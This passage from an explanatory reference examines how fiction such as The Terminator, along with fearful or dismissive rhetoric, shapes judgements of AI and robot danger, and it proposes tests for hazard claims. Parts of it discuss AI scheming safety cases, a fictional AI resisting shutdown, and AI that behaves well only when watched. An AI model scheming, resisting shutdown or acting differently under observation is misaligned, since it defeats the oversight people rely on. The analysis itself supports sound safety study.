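where *news* and *talk* run from 0 (rarely) to 3 (nearly every day). For someone who follows the news daily but rarely talks about technology, each step of viewing goes with a rise of 0.20 points. For someone who talks about it daily but rarely follows the news, it goes with a fall of 0.25.

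Brewer and colleagues suggest that conversation may reinforce menacing images of AI and that positive news may soften them. This is possible, but adding all the combinations of news, talk and viewing explained less than 1% more of the variation in people's later attitudes. The survey also counted all science fiction together, so watching a story about *Star Trek*'s helpful android Data counted the same as watching one about Skynet. More than a third of the original respondents dropped out, and the study covered the first six months of the pandemic.

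### What experiments found

Only an experiment can separate a film's effect on its viewers from differences in who chooses to watch it. In 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran the best-known test, which concerned autonomous weapons. Campaigners against these weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaign of using films to frighten people. Young and Carpenter tested that accusation.

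Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, and varied whether the questions called them "killer robots". They also varied when they asked which science-fiction films and series people had seen. Half answered this before giving their views on the weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards. In their account for Good Authority, Young and Carpenter report that neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

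In an earlier test, Carpenter similarly found that support for a ban campaign didn't depend on whether a survey called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or described it in neutral terms. The name did seem to affect media coverage of the campaign. In *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013), she points out that fictional armed robots vary widely and aren't always villains, so the uprising's place as the standard image needs explaining. She suspects that people were already worried about machines deciding to kill.

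In the 2018 experiment, serious science-fiction fans who had seen many of the films were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. The fans weren't assigned to watch the films, so their greater opposition could come from the films or from the kind of people who watch them. But the experiment did assign the order of the questions, so being reminded of the films may itself have strengthened the fans' opposition. The fans were a small part of the sample, however, and a result that appears only in a small subgroup is more likely to be a fluke.

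Young and Carpenter's account gives no sizes for these effects. With 500 people in each half of the sample and opinion about evenly divided, a difference has to reach roughly 6 percentage points to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed an effect of 2 or 3 points. More importantly, asking people about films is a much weaker stimulus than showing them one.

Pictures can affect how people respond to an argument. In a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, described by Brewer and colleagues, people saw images of AI alongside text about it. Support for AI was lowest among those who saw menacing images, such as Skynet or the Marvel villain Ultron, with a text about AI getting out of control. It was highest among those who saw helpful robots with a text about social progress. Because these groups saw different texts as well as different images, comparing them doesn't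 show how much the images alone contributed. A reaction measured in one sitting may also soon fade.

Appel and co-authors randomly assigned people to watch either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a control film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer understanding of humanoids afterwards. The experiment shows that a film can change how people think about a technology, but it didn't test whether films frighten them.

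Across three experiments, *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) found that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce trust in politics, although many people had assumed they would. The results don't apply directly to AI, but they are good evidence that fiction can change people's views.

### Generals, campaigners and a police dog

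Films can influence experts and officials too. Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon official who criticised "Slaughterbots", wrote in a book that he was "continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate on autonomous weapons". He wondered whether people would fear such weapons if James Cameron had never made the films, according to ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank. This can't be tested, although Talos and *R.U.R.* suggest that people would have attached the fear to another image.

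In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Reynolds (2023) collected references to the Terminator from the American military. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the country's second-highest military officer, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" and asked how anyone would know what was in the mind of an armed machine. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make decisions faster than people do, even if those decisions are bad.

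Selva and Work used the Terminator as a quick way to raise problems that have little to do with its body. Selva's question was about goals and Work's was about the speed of decisions, and both would apply equally to a missile system with no limbs.

People may also dismiss a technology because it sounds like science fiction. General John Shanahan told Congress that people had to believe military AI was "real and not just science fiction". He feared they would not take it seriously until they had seen it work. Vicsek and Pinter similarly worry that people may dismiss a real problem because it sounds like a film.

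Reynolds argues that talk of Terminators distracts from software that sorts intelligence and helps choose targets, and that such talk may encourage an arms race. He documents what officials said but does not identify any decision that the films changed. A general may mention a famous film because it influenced him or because he knows his audience will recognise it.

The case that comes closest to showing fiction's effect on a decision involves a robotic dog that New York's police acquired from Boston Dynamics. The robot reminded many residents of "Metalhead", an episode of *Black Mirror* in which similar machines hunt people. City council members mentioned the resemblance when they denounced the robot, according to Nader and colleagues, and the contract ended in April 2021. The episode clearly supplied an argument, but it may not have decided the outcome, because people can also object to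 a police robot because of cost, privacy or distrust of the police.

The experts at the Royal Society's workshops thought that popular stories could influence policymakers, directly or through voters, and could lead to bad regulation. They based this on experience and judgement and did not measure an effect. Some participants also pointed out that frightening stories about nuclear power had helped to make its engineers more careful, so a story that changes policy may not change it for the worse.

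### Beliefs, images and audiences

Fiction could be connected to views of AI in at least three ways. It could change what people believe, supply images for beliefs they already hold, or attract people who hold those beliefs.

The evidence is strongest that fiction gives people images, which they can use whether or not they believe the story. Most Germans could name the Terminator, but far fewer expected a takeover. Students in Budapest used films to describe futures they considered unlikely, and American defence officials used the image of a robot assassin to talk about a machine's goals and the speed of its decisions.

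People's existing views plausibly attract them to certain films, but nobody has isolated this effect. People who are uneasy about military robots may enjoy films that take their unease seriously, which would explain the fans' stronger opposition even if the films had no effect. People who like technology may also choose science fiction, and their favorable views could mask a negative effect of the films in surveys.

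The evidence that fiction changes beliefs about AI is weak, partly because everyone has already been exposed to such fiction. Young and Carpenter could remind people of fictional killer robots, but they couldn't find a comparable group who had grown up without them. Their result is therefore evidence against a large effect from one more reminder, but we can infer little from it about how forty years of Terminator films may have affected a whole culture.

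Most of the surveys and experiments also date from before people could use modern AI themselves. The students whom Vicsek and Pinter interviewed in 2024–25 relied less on films than the earlier group did, and more on their own experience with tools such as ChatGPT. In June 2026, Bitkom (2026) surveyed 1,003 people in Germany and found that 58% used AI at least occasionally. In the same survey, 69% saw AI mainly as an opportunity and 27% mainly as a danger. Fiction's influence may be shrinking if it matters most where people have no other source of information about AI.

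None of these studies tested whether the Terminator leads people to fear a powerful body and overlook a computer with access to weapons, which is the effect that matters most for arguments about strength. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to watch *The Terminator* or *Colossus* and asking them a month later how an AI might harm someone.

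## How rhetoric works in arguments about dangerous machines

An image such as the Terminator can make a danger easy to picture without making it more likely. Psychologists have studied this gap between how easily people picture a danger and how likely it is since the 1970s, mostly with hazards such as nuclear power and pesticides. Their findings help explain why some warnings about machines frighten people too much, and why a joke or a soothing phrase can lead people to ignore a real danger.

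### Dread, unfamiliarity and outrage

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked people to judge the risks of various activities and technologies, and to rate each on qualities such as how new it was and whether people chose to face it. Two factors explained most of the pattern in these ratings. One was dread, which people feel about dangers that seem uncontrollable, deadly and catastrophic. The other was unfamiliarity, which covers dangers that are new, hard to observe or poorly understood. Slovic later reported that members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power first among 30 risks, while experts ranked it 20th. When researchers repeated the 1978 study almost 40 years later, people put the risks in nearly the same order, and dread mattered more.

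A humanoid robot in a shop is new, and the customers have no control over it. Cars are familiar, so people worry about them less, although a moving car has hundreds of times the energy of a toppling humanoid.

Strong feelings can also stop people from thinking about how likely a harm is. In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) describes two experiments. In one, people said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a $20 penalty or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. In the other, Sunstein asked 83 law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description, and others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful.

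| Outcome | Offer at the lower probability | Offer at the higher probability |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty (median) | $1 for a 1% chance | $18 for a 99% chance |
| Electric shock (median) | $7 for a 1% chance | $10 for a 99% chance |
| Cancer, plain description (mean) | $71 for 1 in a million | $194 for 1 in 100,000 |
| Cancer, gruesome description (mean) | $133 for 1 in a million | $241 for 1 in 100,000 |

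When the chance of harm was 99 times as high, people offered 18 times as much to avoid the penalty but only 1.4 times as much to avoid the shock. A tenfold increase in the cancer risk multiplied the average offer by 2.7 with the plain description and by 1.8 with the gruesome one. The payments were hypothetical and each group had only about 20 students, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Still, someone who hears that a robot could crush a skull may react much the same whether this would happen once a week or once in a thousand years.

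People can also treat a small risk as zero. Sunstein cites a study in which 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt if the chance of dying were one in four million per trip. At that rate, someone who took two trips a day for 55 years would have about a 1% chance of dying in an accident. A household robot could create the same kind of small, repeated risk.

Neglecting probability is a mistake only if somebody can estimate it. Sunstein notes that people who can't may do well to focus on the worst case. This might apply to an AI takeover, since forecasters disagree widely about how likely one is. But focusing on the worst case gives little guidance, because people can imagine a terrible outcome for almost any choice, including not building a machine that might have cured diseases.

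Peter Sandman, an American consultant on risk communication, put the difference between experts and the public into a formula:

perceived risk = hazard + outrage

Outrage here means everything other than expected harm that affects how acceptable a danger is, such as whether people chose it, whether it is fair and whether they trust those in charge. Gruetzmacher (2024), in *Revisiting the Sandman Outrage Model*, points out that Sandman's "hazard" is what risk assessors call risk, because it includes exposure. Sandman added hazard and outrage only because he thought lay readers would understand addition more easily, and Gruetzmacher prefers to multiply them. Multiplying them implies that a machine with no hazard should not worry anyone, however much they distrust its maker, whereas adding them allows for fear of something harmless, which certainly happens.

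The textbook publisher BCcampus repeats Sandman's figure of 0.2 for the correlation between how much a danger harms people and how much it upsets them. With a correlation of 0.2, differences in harm would account for only 4% (0.2²) of the differences in upset.

Sandman (1991), in *Seven Conclusions about Hazard and Outrage*, considers outrage as legitimate as hazard. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, counters that ordinary people make many mistakes about risk, and that sensible laws follow statistical evidence instead. Who is right depends on the objection. Statistics can correct a man who thinks delivery robots kill thousands of people a year, but if he objects because nobody asked him before putting robots on his pavement, he has made no factual mistake.

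### Whether people fear tall, strong robots

Armstrong gives an evolutionary explanation of the Terminator's appeal. In a passage on Goodreads, he compares it to lions, tigers and bears, describes it as tall, strong, aggressive and nearly indestructible, and writes that people are "strongly primed to fear such a being". He considers the robot only "an armed and armored bear" and thinks intelligence is the real danger.

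Armstrong thinks evolution makes people fear machine intelligence too little, but an essay in Quillette (2017) suggests that it makes them fear it too much. The essay argues that our ancestors had reason to fear strangers, and feared them more the more capable they seemed. That may be why powerful AI worries people now. One can invent a plausible ancestral past for almost any fear, so experiments with robots are a better guide.

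In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) had a wheeled robotic table approach 44 seated students, with a tablet inviting them to answer 300 questions. Half the students met a table 95 cm tall, and the rest met the same machine with an extra module that raised it to 132 cm. The taller table caused more discomfort (2.74 against 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 9), and students answered fewer questions for it (81 against 133 on average). Both differences were borderline statistically significant, and neither table made people very uncomfortable.

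*Power-Posing Robots* (Stein, Cimander and Appel, 2022) varied the size and posture of a humanoid robot. Size made no notable difference to how threatening the robot seemed. Posture affected how dominant it seemed, but not how threatening.

In a third study, *Robots in the City*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 25 people pairs of computer-generated pictures of Seoul streets and asked which looked safer. People chose a street with a humanoid over the same street with a small delivery robot 24% of the time. When the alternative was a street with no robot, they chose the humanoid in 19% of daytime comparisons and 37% of night-time ones. They had read that the humanoid patrolled for security, and some felt safer with a robot on a dark street. Others worried that it might malfunction or found it unfamiliar. The humanoid was bigger and stranger than the delivery robot, so size may not explain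 the preference.

People's beliefs about a robot's behaviour seem to matter at least as much as its build. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, had Americans watch videos of robots doing various tasks. They presented the robots either as autonomous and able to disregard commands, or as able only to obey. People who saw the supposedly autonomous robots considered robots in general a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and were more opposed to robotics research.

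In *Safe Spot* (2024), a study of a four-legged robot, participants found its sudden changes of direction threatening. People who had met such a robot before rated it slightly less safe than people who knew it only from videos did (3.3 against 3.5), the opposite of what the researchers expected. The two groups kept about the same distance from it.

Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of capability. They compared a humanoid robot with an android, a robot built to look almost exactly like a person. People found the android more threatening than the humanoid only when told that the robots could outperform humans at physical and mental tasks. Because the description included both, the result can't separate fear of strength from fear of intelligence.

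Armstrong's claim therefore has only weak support. None of these experiments varied strength alone or had a robot behave aggressively, so no participant faced anything like the creature he describes. How people reacted to autonomous robots also counts against his worry that people overlook a machine's mind.

### When an appeal to fear is reasonable

The philosopher Douglas Walton argued in *Scare Tactics* (2000) that an appeal to fear can be sound practical reasoning. The speaker describes a frightening outcome, claims that a course of action will cause it, and concludes that the listener should do something else. The listener can challenge the appeal by asking whether the outcome deserves fear, how likely it is, and whether the recommended action would prevent it. Walton considers the appeal a fallacy when the fear is irrelevant to the issue under discussion, or when the speaker uses it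 to keep the audience from asking these questions.

Brooks's advice to stay 3 metres from a walking humanoid meets these standards fairly well. The injury could be serious, and someone 3 metres away is out of the robot's reach. Stepping back takes almost no effort, so even a small chance of a fall justifies it. Banning humanoids from every home would be a far greater burden, so a case for a ban would need an estimate of how often they fall.

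"Slaughterbots" does worse because, although its outcome deserves fear, the film gives no probability and doesn't show that a treaty between governments would keep such drones away from terrorists. People who oppose restrictions also appeal to fear, for instance by warning that safety rules will let a hostile country build stronger AI first. Walton's questions apply equally to that warning, so the speaker should explain how likely the rules are to make the rival win and whether dropping them would prevent that.

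A frightening description can also correct a mistake. Sunstein argues in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that people are far more likely to protect themselves after being reminded of real cases in which things went wrong. A factory has good reason to appeal to new workers' fear by showing them how a robot pinned a man against a steel pole.

### A robot "attacks" a customer

A verb such as "attacks" can imply a motive that nobody has established. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store*, an entry in its incident monitor, describes a robot that kicked and punched after someone pushed it, until several staff members restrained it and switched it off. The entry, which an AI wrote, leaves open whether the robot was acting autonomously or a person was operating it remotely. It lists physical injury as the type of harm but doesn't describe any injury.

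Attacking someone means trying to hurt them, so the headline implies that the robot had a goal. But the kicks may have been quick steps to regain its balance, and if a person was controlling it, any intention to hurt the customer was the operator's.

"Malfunctions" would be no better than "attacks", because the robot may have been working as programmed or following its operator's commands. "Staff restrain humanoid robot after customer pushes it" would fit the account without implying a cause for the robot's behavior. It would also keep the most worrying detail, that several people were needed to stop a machine standing among shoppers.

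### Two mistakes about fiction

In a 2007 essay on generalising from fictional evidence, Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised people who cite films such as *The Terminator* in discussions of what AI will do. A screenwriter has not observed the future, so a film provides no data about it. The film can still distort a discussion, because people start from its version of events, instead of the evidence, and argue about how far reality will differ from it.

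Each added detail makes a story more convincing to watch but less likely to come true as a whole. If a plot depends on five independent events, each with a 50% chance, the chance that all five happen is about 3% (0.5⁵).

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a related error, which he called good-story bias. People judge which futures are realistic partly from films and novels, which tend to depict entertaining events. Bostrom thought humanity's sudden extinction, without warning or heroes, could be much more probable than a war in which people drive off an army of robots, but it would make a less entertaining film. On his account, films can make people too relaxed about dull dangers as well as too worried about exciting ones.

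The opposite mistake is to dismiss a danger because a film has shown it. Whether a film should change anyone's mind depends on how well films track real dangers:

new odds of the danger = old odds × (chance of such a film if the danger is real) / (chance of such a film if it is not)

Studios make films about comets, which do hit planets, and about vampires, which don't exist. A danger is therefore probably about as likely to appear in films if it is real as if it isn't, so its appearance in films should hardly change our estimate of whether it is real. *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* didn't make a comet strike less likely. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that they helped efforts to detect dangerous asteroids win political support, although a comet had hit Jupiter a few years earlier and made the news.

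### How much AI risk resembles "The Terminator"

Many people who warn about AI reject comparisons to *The Terminator*. The journalist Kelsey Piper said that AI risk doesn't look much like the film, and called the idea of robots that come to loathe humanity and shoot everyone "ridiculous". A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug, replies that the film and the serious concern share two premises: people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals.

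The charge about hatred is also wrong about the Terminator films. In the first film, Skynet decides to exterminate people because it sees them all as a threat. In the second, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back. Armstrong's spam filter acts for the same reason. As skluug puts it, the plot is one of "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals can give a machine reasons to protect itself.

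Armstrong's objection, that the Terminator lacks extreme intelligence, is about how a machine would do harm. Vice complains that the films' disasters are "big and loud", whereas today's chatbots influence people through flattery. Even skluug concedes that the films' war between people and machines is fairly balanced and that the machines never do anything very clever. A film in which people stood no chance would be hard to write, so skluug concludes that the real danger may be "worse than Terminator".

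Attempts to correct the image can understate the role of weapons. In a Vox article, Dylan Matthews wrote that an AI disaster would be creepier than the film, and he presented one scenario as machines persuading people. Paul Christiano, the researcher who devised the scenario, replied that by "influence" he had meant influence over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example.

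The comparison therefore describes the premises and the motive quite well, but it suggests a visible enemy and a long war that people might win. It also provides no evidence that the premises are true. Here skluug overreaches by saying that people write stories about AI turning on humanity because it might really happen, since vampire stories are also popular and vampires aren't real.

skluug suspects that many experts avoid the comparison because they don't want to sound silly. That may be true, and it is a fair criticism of their candour. But even if they avoid it for a bad reason, they could still be right that it misleads.

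### "Hoax", "science fiction" and "just unplug it"

Dismissive phrases deserve the same scrutiny as frightening ones. Someone who calls a warning a hoax is accusing the people giving it of deliberate deceit, and needs evidence that they don't believe what they say. Even if they don't, the danger could still exist. Many people who warn about AI have done so for years, often somewhat damaging their reputations, which suggests that most of them are sincere, though they could still be wrong.

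"Science fiction" is vaguer. It may just mean that the idea has appeared in a story, or it may mean that no existing technology could do such a thing. People can check the second claim, but they need to keep checking it, because talking computers and walking robots were both science fiction within living memory.

"Just unplug it" is a short version of Gyges's argument about control, but the word "just" hides several conditions. People have to notice the danger in time, agree to act, reach every power supply that matters, and manage without whatever the machine was doing for them. A laboratory can easily meet these conditions with one robot arm, but a hospital that depended on an AI system would find it hard to manage without it.

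Ridicule often works by choosing a weak example. An essay in Edge tells readers not to fear "the malevolent toaster, weaponized Roomba, or larcenous ATM". People don't fear toasters, so the list makes the whole subject look foolish before the argument begins. The essay then gives reasons to expect humans to win, including cunning, deception and teamwork. Readers can evaluate these reasons, for example by asking whether AI systems can also deceive and cooperate.

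Explaining where a fear comes from is another way to avoid asking whether it is justified. The essay in Quillette traces worry about AI to ancient suspicion of strangers, and Armstrong traces worry about robots to ancient fear of predators. Both explanations could be correct and the machines could still be dangerous, just as rattlesnakes are venomous even though people's wariness of snakes may well be inborn.

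### Who gains from alarm or reassurance

Sandman observes that when a hazard is small, most people should want little outrage about it, but that activists may need an issue, regulators a victory, and contractors or bureaucrats a bigger budget. He has interests too. The *Dr. Peter M. Sandman Biography* (2014) describes a career spent helping companies and governments through controversies that threatened their reputations, so his clients often had reason to want the public calmer. But he also tells them that they usually can't reduce outrage much until they change their own organisations, which they probably don't want to hear.

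AI companies can gain from both warnings and reassurances. A warning that AI may soon overpower humanity makes a company's product sound powerful, while a reassurance makes it easier to sell and harder to regulate. Campaigners and researchers who warn about AI may depend on donors who share their fears. In the lawsuit over Figure's robots, both the former safety chief and the company have money at stake.

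A claim can be true even if the speaker stands to gain from it. The speaker's interest matters most when the speaker also controls the evidence, as Waymo does with much of the data behind its safety comparison, because outsiders then have to trust the speaker's choices. It matters much less when anyone can check the reasoning. Brooks might profit if people came to distrust robots with legs, but any reader can redo his calculation about large humanoids and find that it understates the danger.

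## Tests for telling a real hazard from dramatic framing

A true warning can sound melodramatic and a false reassurance can sound sensible, so the tone of a claim is a poor guide to whether a machine is dangerous. Eight questions are more useful:

1. By what steps would the machine cause the harm?
2. Has anyone measured the necessary capability in that system?
3. Who is within reach?
4. Which safeguards would have to fail?
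5. How does the danger compare with that of the person or machine it replaces?
6. Does the claim still hold in neutral wording?
7. What observation would lower the estimate of the danger?
8. Does an equally good "it could happen" argument support the opposite conclusion?

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed the eighth question, and one close to the fifth, in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005). The first four and the seventh adapt questions that safety engineers ask. The question about wording and the combination of all eight are this reference's own. Nobody has tested whether the list helps people judge dangers better.

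Reassuring claims need the same scrutiny. Someone who calls a machine safe should say which steps towards harm are impossible or unlikely, which safeguards they are relying on, and what observation would raise their estimate of the risk.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod fire

Engineers who want to use a dangerous system often have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

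*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. One objective might be that an advanced AI model has less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer argues from the evidence that the model meets this objective, and the scope covers who may use the model and how. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

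That assumption makes sense when a company wants to release a product. It would not work for judging claims in general, because someone who presumed every machine unsafe would believe every warning. Under the eight tests, whoever makes a claim, alarming or reassuring, has to support it.

A safety case can also be worthless. In September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturers had written a safety case that declared the aircraft safe. Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry, recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that nobody had properly dealt with 40% of the risks in it, including the fatal one. The safety case did not address the lack of a fire-suppression system in a bay where fuel could reach pipes at 400 degrees.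 The people who flew and repaired the aircraft had no part in writing it, and few knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave complained that people wrote such documents to argue that a system was safe, when they should have looked for reasons it might not be. He recommended calling them "risk cases", but Feakins and colleagues report that industry authorities, including the Ministry of Defence, have reviewed and rejected risk cases. A new name would not have stopped a careless author anyway. The eight tests are open to the same abuse, since people can choose answers that suit a conclusion they have already reached.

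### Steps, capability, people and safeguards

Asking for the steps that lead to harm gives critics something definite to check. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). The company argued that a scheming model would need to understand its own situation and be as good at stealth as the most skilled humans, and that Gemini fell short.

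An outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), disputes the need for such stealth. Its examples include the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in August 2012 after faulty code sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes, without anyone having to hide anything. The reviewers could challenge this step because DeepMind had written out its reasoning. But a danger can be real before anyone can describe every step. For example, doctors linked smoking to lung cancer before they understood how smoke caused it.

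People often support a claim about one system with evidence about another, such as a prototype or a machine in a film. Measuring the system itself avoids this, but requires first defining what the system is. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the reviewers couldn't tell whether the safety case covered only the language model or also any tools and memory connected to it. Measurements also go out of date. The same paper points out that developers are actively trying to give models some of the abilities whose absence the safety case relies on.

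Exposure can be just as unclear for software. DeepMind's safety case covers "internal deployment", which could mean a small research team or all of Google, whose roughly 185,000 employees run Search, Android and Chrome. The reviewers based the rigour they demanded on severity, exposure and controllability, as the car industry does. A model that works on Android could affect far more people than one that sorts a laboratory's files. The number of people near a machine is a good measure of exposure for a robot arm, but a poor one for a program that can send messages or a disease that can spread.

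Naming the safeguards shows how many things have to go wrong, and whether one fault could defeat them all. Suppose a robot has three safeguards, each of which fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. If all three depend on the same computer, and it fails once in 100 times, they fail together about once in 100 times, or 10,000 times as often. A list of safeguards is also misleading if nobody checks that they work, because it might include, for example, a fence that workers regularly climb over.

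### Comparison, wording and evidence that would change an estimate

Whether a danger is a reason to reject a machine depends on what people would use instead. A driverless car that sometimes injures people may still be a good choice if human drivers would injure more. Hansson makes a similar point with his test of alternative causes, which excludes a harm if it would be just as plausible without the technology. His example is the fear that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor. Almost any useful invention could do that, so it is not a reason to object to nanotechnology in particular.

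Comparing averages can miss a danger that the old arrangement never had, such as one faulty update affecting a whole fleet of cars.

A reader can separate what happened from what a writer has added by replacing "attacked", "refused" or "went rogue" with a description of the movement, its speed and the people nearby, then checking whether the claim is still alarming. Soothing words such as "glitch" need the same treatment. The test has a weakness, because bland language can hide a real danger. If a robot crushed a man against a pole, "The robot made unplanned contact with an employee" would be neutral but leave out the most important fact. And if good evidence shows that a machine did try to hurt someone, "attacked" is the right word.

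Asking what would lower an estimate shows whether the speaker is learning from evidence. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case wanted it to say what observed behaviour would make it invalid, and people who give warnings can do the same. Probability theory requires this. If an observation would raise someone's estimate, its absence has to lower the estimate, at least slightly:

*P*(danger) = *P*(danger if trouble appears) × *P*(trouble appears) + *P*(danger if none appears) × *P*(none appears)

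Suppose someone puts the chance that a robot is dangerous at 10%. They think a test has a 20% chance of finding a problem, and that finding one would raise their estimate to 30%. If the test finds nothing, their estimate must fall to 5%, because 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.1. Someone who stayed at 10% would be changing their estimate only in response to bad results.

People who disagree about AI may be looking for different evidence. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study that brought together sceptics and people worried about AI to find out what would change their minds. The sceptics mostly named the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. People often argue about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, but these mattered much less. In many cases, settling one group's uncertainties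 would not have persuaded the other.

This test works less well for an AI that might behave well only while people are watching, because its good behaviour would then be weak evidence of safety. Someone who argues that an AI might do this should name other evidence that would reassure them, such as findings from examining the model's internal workings.

### Hansson's symmetry test

Hansson developed his test for arguments about nanotechnology. Critics feared machines that could copy themselves and replace humanity, while enthusiasts hoped for tiny devices that would cure major diseases. Nobody knew whether engineers could build either, so nobody could calculate a useful probability. Both sides used what Hansson calls mere possibility arguments. The negative version runs:

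- *A* can lead to *B*.
- *B* should not happen.
- Therefore *A* should not happen.

The positive version replaces "should not" with "should". Such arguments can be reasonable. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and prepares to pull the trigger for fun. Another visitor warns him that it might be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but the mere possibility is reason enough to stop, since the man could die and would lose nothing of value by putting the pistol down.

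People can invent such arguments without limit. Almost any action, or doing nothing, could provoke a quarrel that eventually led to a war. Hansson therefore warns against considering only the possibilities that somebody has happened to mention, and against choosing those that support one's own side. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Hansson notes that the debate can become especially lopsided when only one side has determined or well-funded supporters.

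His main remedy, the test of alternative effects, is to look for an opposite outcome, *B′*. The original argument fails if, when *A* happens, *B′* is at least as plausible as *B*, and bringing about *B′* is at least as important as avoiding *B*.

Hansson applies this to a fear that armies could use insect-sized flying robots as weapons. The same robots could gather intelligence, and if countries knew more about each other's forces, they might be less likely to go to war. A critic could answer that terrorists might use the robots too, and a supporter could reply that using the robots to spy on terrorists would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson doesn't decide who is right. He argues that people have to examine both the weapon and its other uses before drawing a conclusion.

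If *B* and *B′* are equally plausible and important, they cancel out, which removes that objection to *A* but gives no reason to do *A*. The test applies only when evidence doesn't make one outcome more likely than the other. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, calls symmetry arguments "weak and preliminary" because more detailed reasoning will eventually replace them. Importance is also hard to judge, since the people who would benefit from *B′* may not be those *B* would kill.

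Research can sometimes settle whether a hazard is real. In 1969 some people feared that a new substance, "polywater", would turn all the water on Earth into more of itself, but scientists soon showed that it did not exist. No study can prove that the MMR vaccine has never contributed to autism in any child. But Hansson points out that autism is no more common among vaccinated people, and nobody has found a plausible way for the vaccine to cause it. Without evidence of a link, it is just as possible that the vaccine protects against autism.

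Hansson lists three signs that a possible danger deserves more attention than others: it is new, it has no limits in space or time, or it interferes with a complex system in balance. A self-copying machine that escaped into the wild would have all three, while a robot that might break a shopkeeper's arm would have at most one.

### Disasters that have not happened yet

A serious objection to strict tests is that requiring a record of injuries would mean dismissing every new kind of accident before it first happened. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to be useful, but concedes that by the time there is concrete evidence of such a danger, "it may be too late". It also observes that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions.

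None of the eight tests requires that anyone has already been harmed. Before the Nimrod caught fire, an inspector could have named the fuel, the hot pipes, the crew and the missing fire-suppression system, and that warning would have passed the most important tests.

One substitute for a record of injuries is to test the parts of a possible disaster separately. For example, researchers could learn that a robot was able to crush a person's head by comparing its force with the strength of bone. But parts that work separately may not work together. If an AI succeeded half the time at each of three tasks (planning an attack, operating a controller and hiding its actions), and these successes were independent, it would manage all three in only one attempt in eight.

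Near misses are another substitute, if people take notice of them. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s without alarming the people responsible. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the inquiry's finding of a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. To decide whether that history was a warning or a reassurance, someone had to ask how close each leak had come to starting a fire.

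Models can estimate the chance of something that has never happened, but they can be badly wrong. An influential American study in 1975 predicted that a nuclear reactor's core would be damaged once in 20,000 years of operation. Hansson (2016), in *Evaluating the Uncertainties*, compares this with about 15,000 years of combined reactor operation, which included ten such accidents, or one every 1,500 years. The predicted rate implies fewer than one. The comparison is a little unfair, because the study modelled two American reactors and the accidents involved many designs. Even so, Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, is right that a sensible decision-maker allows for mistakes in experts' exact probabilities.

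Some feared hazards can be tested against similar events in nature. When people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth, physicists could point out that particles from space with at least as much energy constantly hit the planet. Robots and advanced AI have no natural equivalent this close.

A claim that fails a test may still be true, but as stated it gives little reason to raise one's estimate of the danger. A bad argument for a danger doesn't reduce the danger either, so the estimate should stay roughly where it was.

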